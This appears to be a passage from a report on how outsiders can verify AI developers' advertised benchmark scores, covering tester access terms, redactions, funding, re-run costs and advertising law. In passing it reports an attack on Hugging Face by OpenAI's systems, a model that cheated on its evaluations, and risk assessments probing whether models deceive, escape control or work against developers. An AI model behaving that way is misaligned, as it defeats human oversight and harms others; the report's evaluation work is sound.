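The third step would have put Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores side by side in OpenAI's announcement. The fourth would stop developers from withdrawing results after seeing them, which MLPerf Storage allows companies to do. The second step is weaker because the developer still picks the benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked several months more advanced on DeepSeek's chosen tests than on CAISI's. A tester could correct for this by adding its own fixed set of benchmarks, chosen before it sees the model.

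A week is enough time to run most benchmarks, since a tester can run many tasks at once, but it leaves little time to find out why two scores differ. If testers take longer, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime. One solution is to give testers more than one version. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A tester with both can measure how much the late changes affect the score, which outsiders could not do for o3's FrontierMath score.

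The proposal would also let outsiders run one developer's private benchmarks on other developers' models. OpenAI's hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra would be easier to interpret next to rates for Claude and Gemini, and the tester could report how many questions the benchmark contains. However, OpenAI would have to let its private questions pass through its competitors' computers.

### Crash tests and company accounts

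One of the proposal's two precedents is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

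The comparison with AI works better after a model's release than before it. Anyone with enough money can buy a car and crash-test it, so a carmaker gains little by refusing to take part. The same is true of a model that anyone can pay to use. But before launch, only the developer can supply a checkpoint, so a refusal prevents the test.

Financial audits are closer to what a check of launch scores would need. An auditor examines a company's own records, and an outsider would need an AI developer's records to tell a mistaken score from an invented one. The United States adopted standard accounting rules after the Great Depression, and in 2002, after a series of corporate scandals, it created a board to oversee auditors. The companies involved in those scandals already had auditors, which suggests that an outside signature on a report is not enough. Listed companies must also be audited, whereas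 the proposal for AI would be voluntary, at least at first.

### Whether one company's example moves the others

According to the proposal, one developer's participation could be enough to start the system, because every competitor's refusal would then be conspicuous. A refusal is embarrassing only if buyers notice who is missing, though, and the storage industry gives little support for the idea. American makers left SPC-1 while Huawei stayed, and several of the biggest suppliers of AI storage skip MLPerf without any obvious loss of business.

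Events in AI in late 2026 are a better test. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

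One company's example seems to have influenced another, but OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise more closely than it matched the terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

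Competition may not have been the main cause either. Altman made the promise after details emerged of an attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

Large customers could apply more direct pressure by refusing to sign contracts for models that no outsider has tested. This would work only if they were willing to go without those models.

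### The terms that testers have accepted

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis avoid most of these negotiations by testing models after release, with the same access as any customer. Many storage makers forbid customers to publish benchmark results. If AI developers do too, they do not seem to enforce the ban widely, since most of the GPT-5 scores that Reuel and colleagues collected came from outsiders. A provider's terms may still restrict publication, so they are worth reading before publishing.

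The maker of a benchmark has some bargaining power, because developers want a score on it at launch. ARC Prize published Astra's lower score on launch day, so OpenAI evidently did not block publication.

Organisations that assess risk need more from the developer and have accepted more restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) summarises the terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

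| Tester and company | What the tester can use | The company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR and OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol before release, including its private reasoning | OpenAI had to review and approve it |
| METR and Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls in them |
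| Transluce and OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected internal tests and their records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training checkpoints and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what its staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |

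These powers matter even when the company does not use them. METR reports that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did not change the evaluation's conclusions, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on such information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

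A right to publish can also be worth less than it seems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

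This is probably because METR had seen much more. The older review was based only on an internal report, while the later assessment drew on secrets that Anthropic said could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which redactions affected them. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would normally check it.

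Redactions on that scale can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR states that the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

Apollo's project shows why a tester should also secure the right to describe its own working conditions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI now took the scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but they know about the dispute because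 Apollo had insisted on being free to explain the limits on its work. Transluce will likewise list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will report its conditions using AEF-1, which its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* describes as a standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

### Risk assessments do not confirm advertised scores

These assessments mostly test whether a model might deceive people or escape their control. At OpenAI, METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Apollo is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce comes closest to checking benchmarks, because it will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. But none of the three has set out to re-run the benchmarks behind the scores in a launch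 announcement. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

An assessment of a model by METR or Apollo therefore does not mean that either organization confirmed the model's score on a coding test. Their assessments can reveal problems that re-running a benchmark would not. For example, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

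Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. Advertised benchmark scores are much easier to check, and come close to meeting that standard once the developer has stated the settings. A tester needs access to the model, those settings and the questions, but not to training data or staff messages.

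Companies are usually allowed to approve a report to protect their secrets, a reason that hardly applies to a re-run. Anyone who commissions a re-run can reasonably insist that the tester publish without approval. A few days' notice is still sensible, because it lets the developer point out mistakes such as the cut-off answers that gave Pythia a score of zero.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A longer delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but not for a low benchmark score, which endangers nobody. Transluce's policy similarly treats security vulnerabilities separately from most flaws in a model's behaviour.

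### Who pays the testers

A tester can take no money from developers and still depend on them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and free tokens. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which pays for the computing, devices and temporary workspace and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

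Testers value early access, and a developer can withhold it next time. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, most of which anyone can download. METR may prefer to work with companies when it can, but the list shows how much of its work on the leading American models has depended on the developers' consent.

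In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants METR. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they matter less for a re-run of a public benchmark, because a doubtful reader can ask someone else to repeat it.

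Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, according to EconoTimes.

Epoch AI's record suggests that sponsors do not always get favourable results. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had advertised. OpenRouter donated the credits for Epoch AI's comparison of hosting companies, and Epoch AI reported a fault in how OpenRouter passed on the effort setting. However, a tester may skip a test that would upset a sponsor without readers ever hearing about it, which is a good reason to agree on the benchmarks in advance.

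### What a re-run costs

The computing for a question-and-answer benchmark is cheap:

cost = questions × runs × tokens per answer × price per token

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, at a price of $25 per million tokens. One run then costs about $50, ignoring the small cost of input tokens. Epoch AI says testers usually average 8 to 32 runs, which would cost about $400 to $1,600. To save money, Epoch AI used only four runs when it compared hosts.

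Tests of agents can cost far more. The May 2026 proposal calls for a pair of scores, one in each harness. For Astra at maximum effort, ARC Prize's pair cost about $43,000, roughly 100 times as much as the eight runs of GPQA Diamond in the example above. Averaging five runs of each would cost about $215,000. ARC Prize's full table for Astra, which covers six effort levels in both harnesses, cost about $357,000.

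A developer of leading models could pay this easily, but a university department could not, which is the practical reason to take developers' money or free tokens despite the conflict of interest.

A tester on a small budget can start with a sample of the benchmark's tasks. If a benchmark has 500 tasks and a model solves 75% of them, running a random 100 would cost about a fifth as much as the full test and would usually give a score within 8 points of the full result. That is enough to detect a 15-point gap, but detecting a 5-point gap would require the full test or the developer's result for each task.

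Staff time can cost more than the computing. Epoch AI calls the search for a host that reproduces a known score "laborious and costly", and six people at Apollo worked for four months, the equivalent of two years' work for one person.

### Checking that the tested model is the one on sale

A product tested early may differ from the one later released. Review samples of Kingston's V300 drive, for example, were faster than the drives later sold in shops. For AI models, the May 2026 proposal acknowledges that it is difficult to verify that the tested checkpoint matches the released model.

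A tester may also receive a version that customers will never get. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safety restrictions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* confirms that the model was not yet on sale. An unrestricted version can help show what a model could do if misused, but its score may not match the product's.

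The simplest check is to buy access after launch through an ordinary account, which the developer cannot recognise as the tester's, and repeat part of the test with the same harness and effort setting. The number of runs determines how small a change the tester can detect. In the earlier example of a model with 20 uncertain questions on GPQA Diamond, one run varied by about 1.1 points:

one run before launch and one after: 1.96 × 1.1 × √2 ≈ 3.0 points

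four runs before and four after: 3.0 ÷ √4 ≈ 1.5 points

A drop larger than this is unlikely to be chance. At the same assumed prices, four runs on each side would cost a few hundred dollars and let the tester detect a loss of 2 points.

Matching scores do not prove that the two versions are identical, because a developer could change the model in ways that one benchmark does not detect. Epoch AI notes that technical methods can sometimes detect whether a host is running a compressed version of a model that anyone can download. These methods require a correct local copy for comparison and details of the host's software, so they are little help with a model that exists only on its developer's computers. An embedded assessor could compare the tested and released files directly, if the developer agreed.

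### What regulators require of an advertised score

Official guidance on benchmark scores is mostly voluntary. NIST published its practices for automated benchmark evaluations as a draft, took comments until 31 March 2026 and made them optional for developers and testers. NIST has also started to run its own tests on data that models have not seen, which protects against memorised answers in a way that guidance on reporting cannot. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the testing programme will begin with models that handle both images and text.

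Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, with some exceptions. Like the work of METR and Apollo, these evaluations concern serious risks to the public. The code does not require anyone to re-run the benchmarks reported in a launch announcement.

General advertising law applies to such scores more directly. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, although Workado said it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The 98% figure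 may have been true of academic writing, much as a drive's peak specification is true under the maker's settings. But the advertised claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register notice (2025).

The complaint treats a claim as unlawful if it is false or misleading, or if the company lacked good evidence for it at the time, so the FTC did not have to show that Workado had invented the number. The final order, dated August 2025 (Goodman and Metrey, 2025, *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert*), forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. According to the FTC, Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

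The order binds only Workado, and because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations. But the complaint relied on section 5(a) of the FTC Act, a general ban on deceptive business practices that could also apply to an AI developer's benchmark table. A developer that states its settings and keeps its records would probably be safe. It is harder to judge a comparison like the one OpenAI made between Astra and its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, where both scores were genuine but only a footnote mentioned the special harness.
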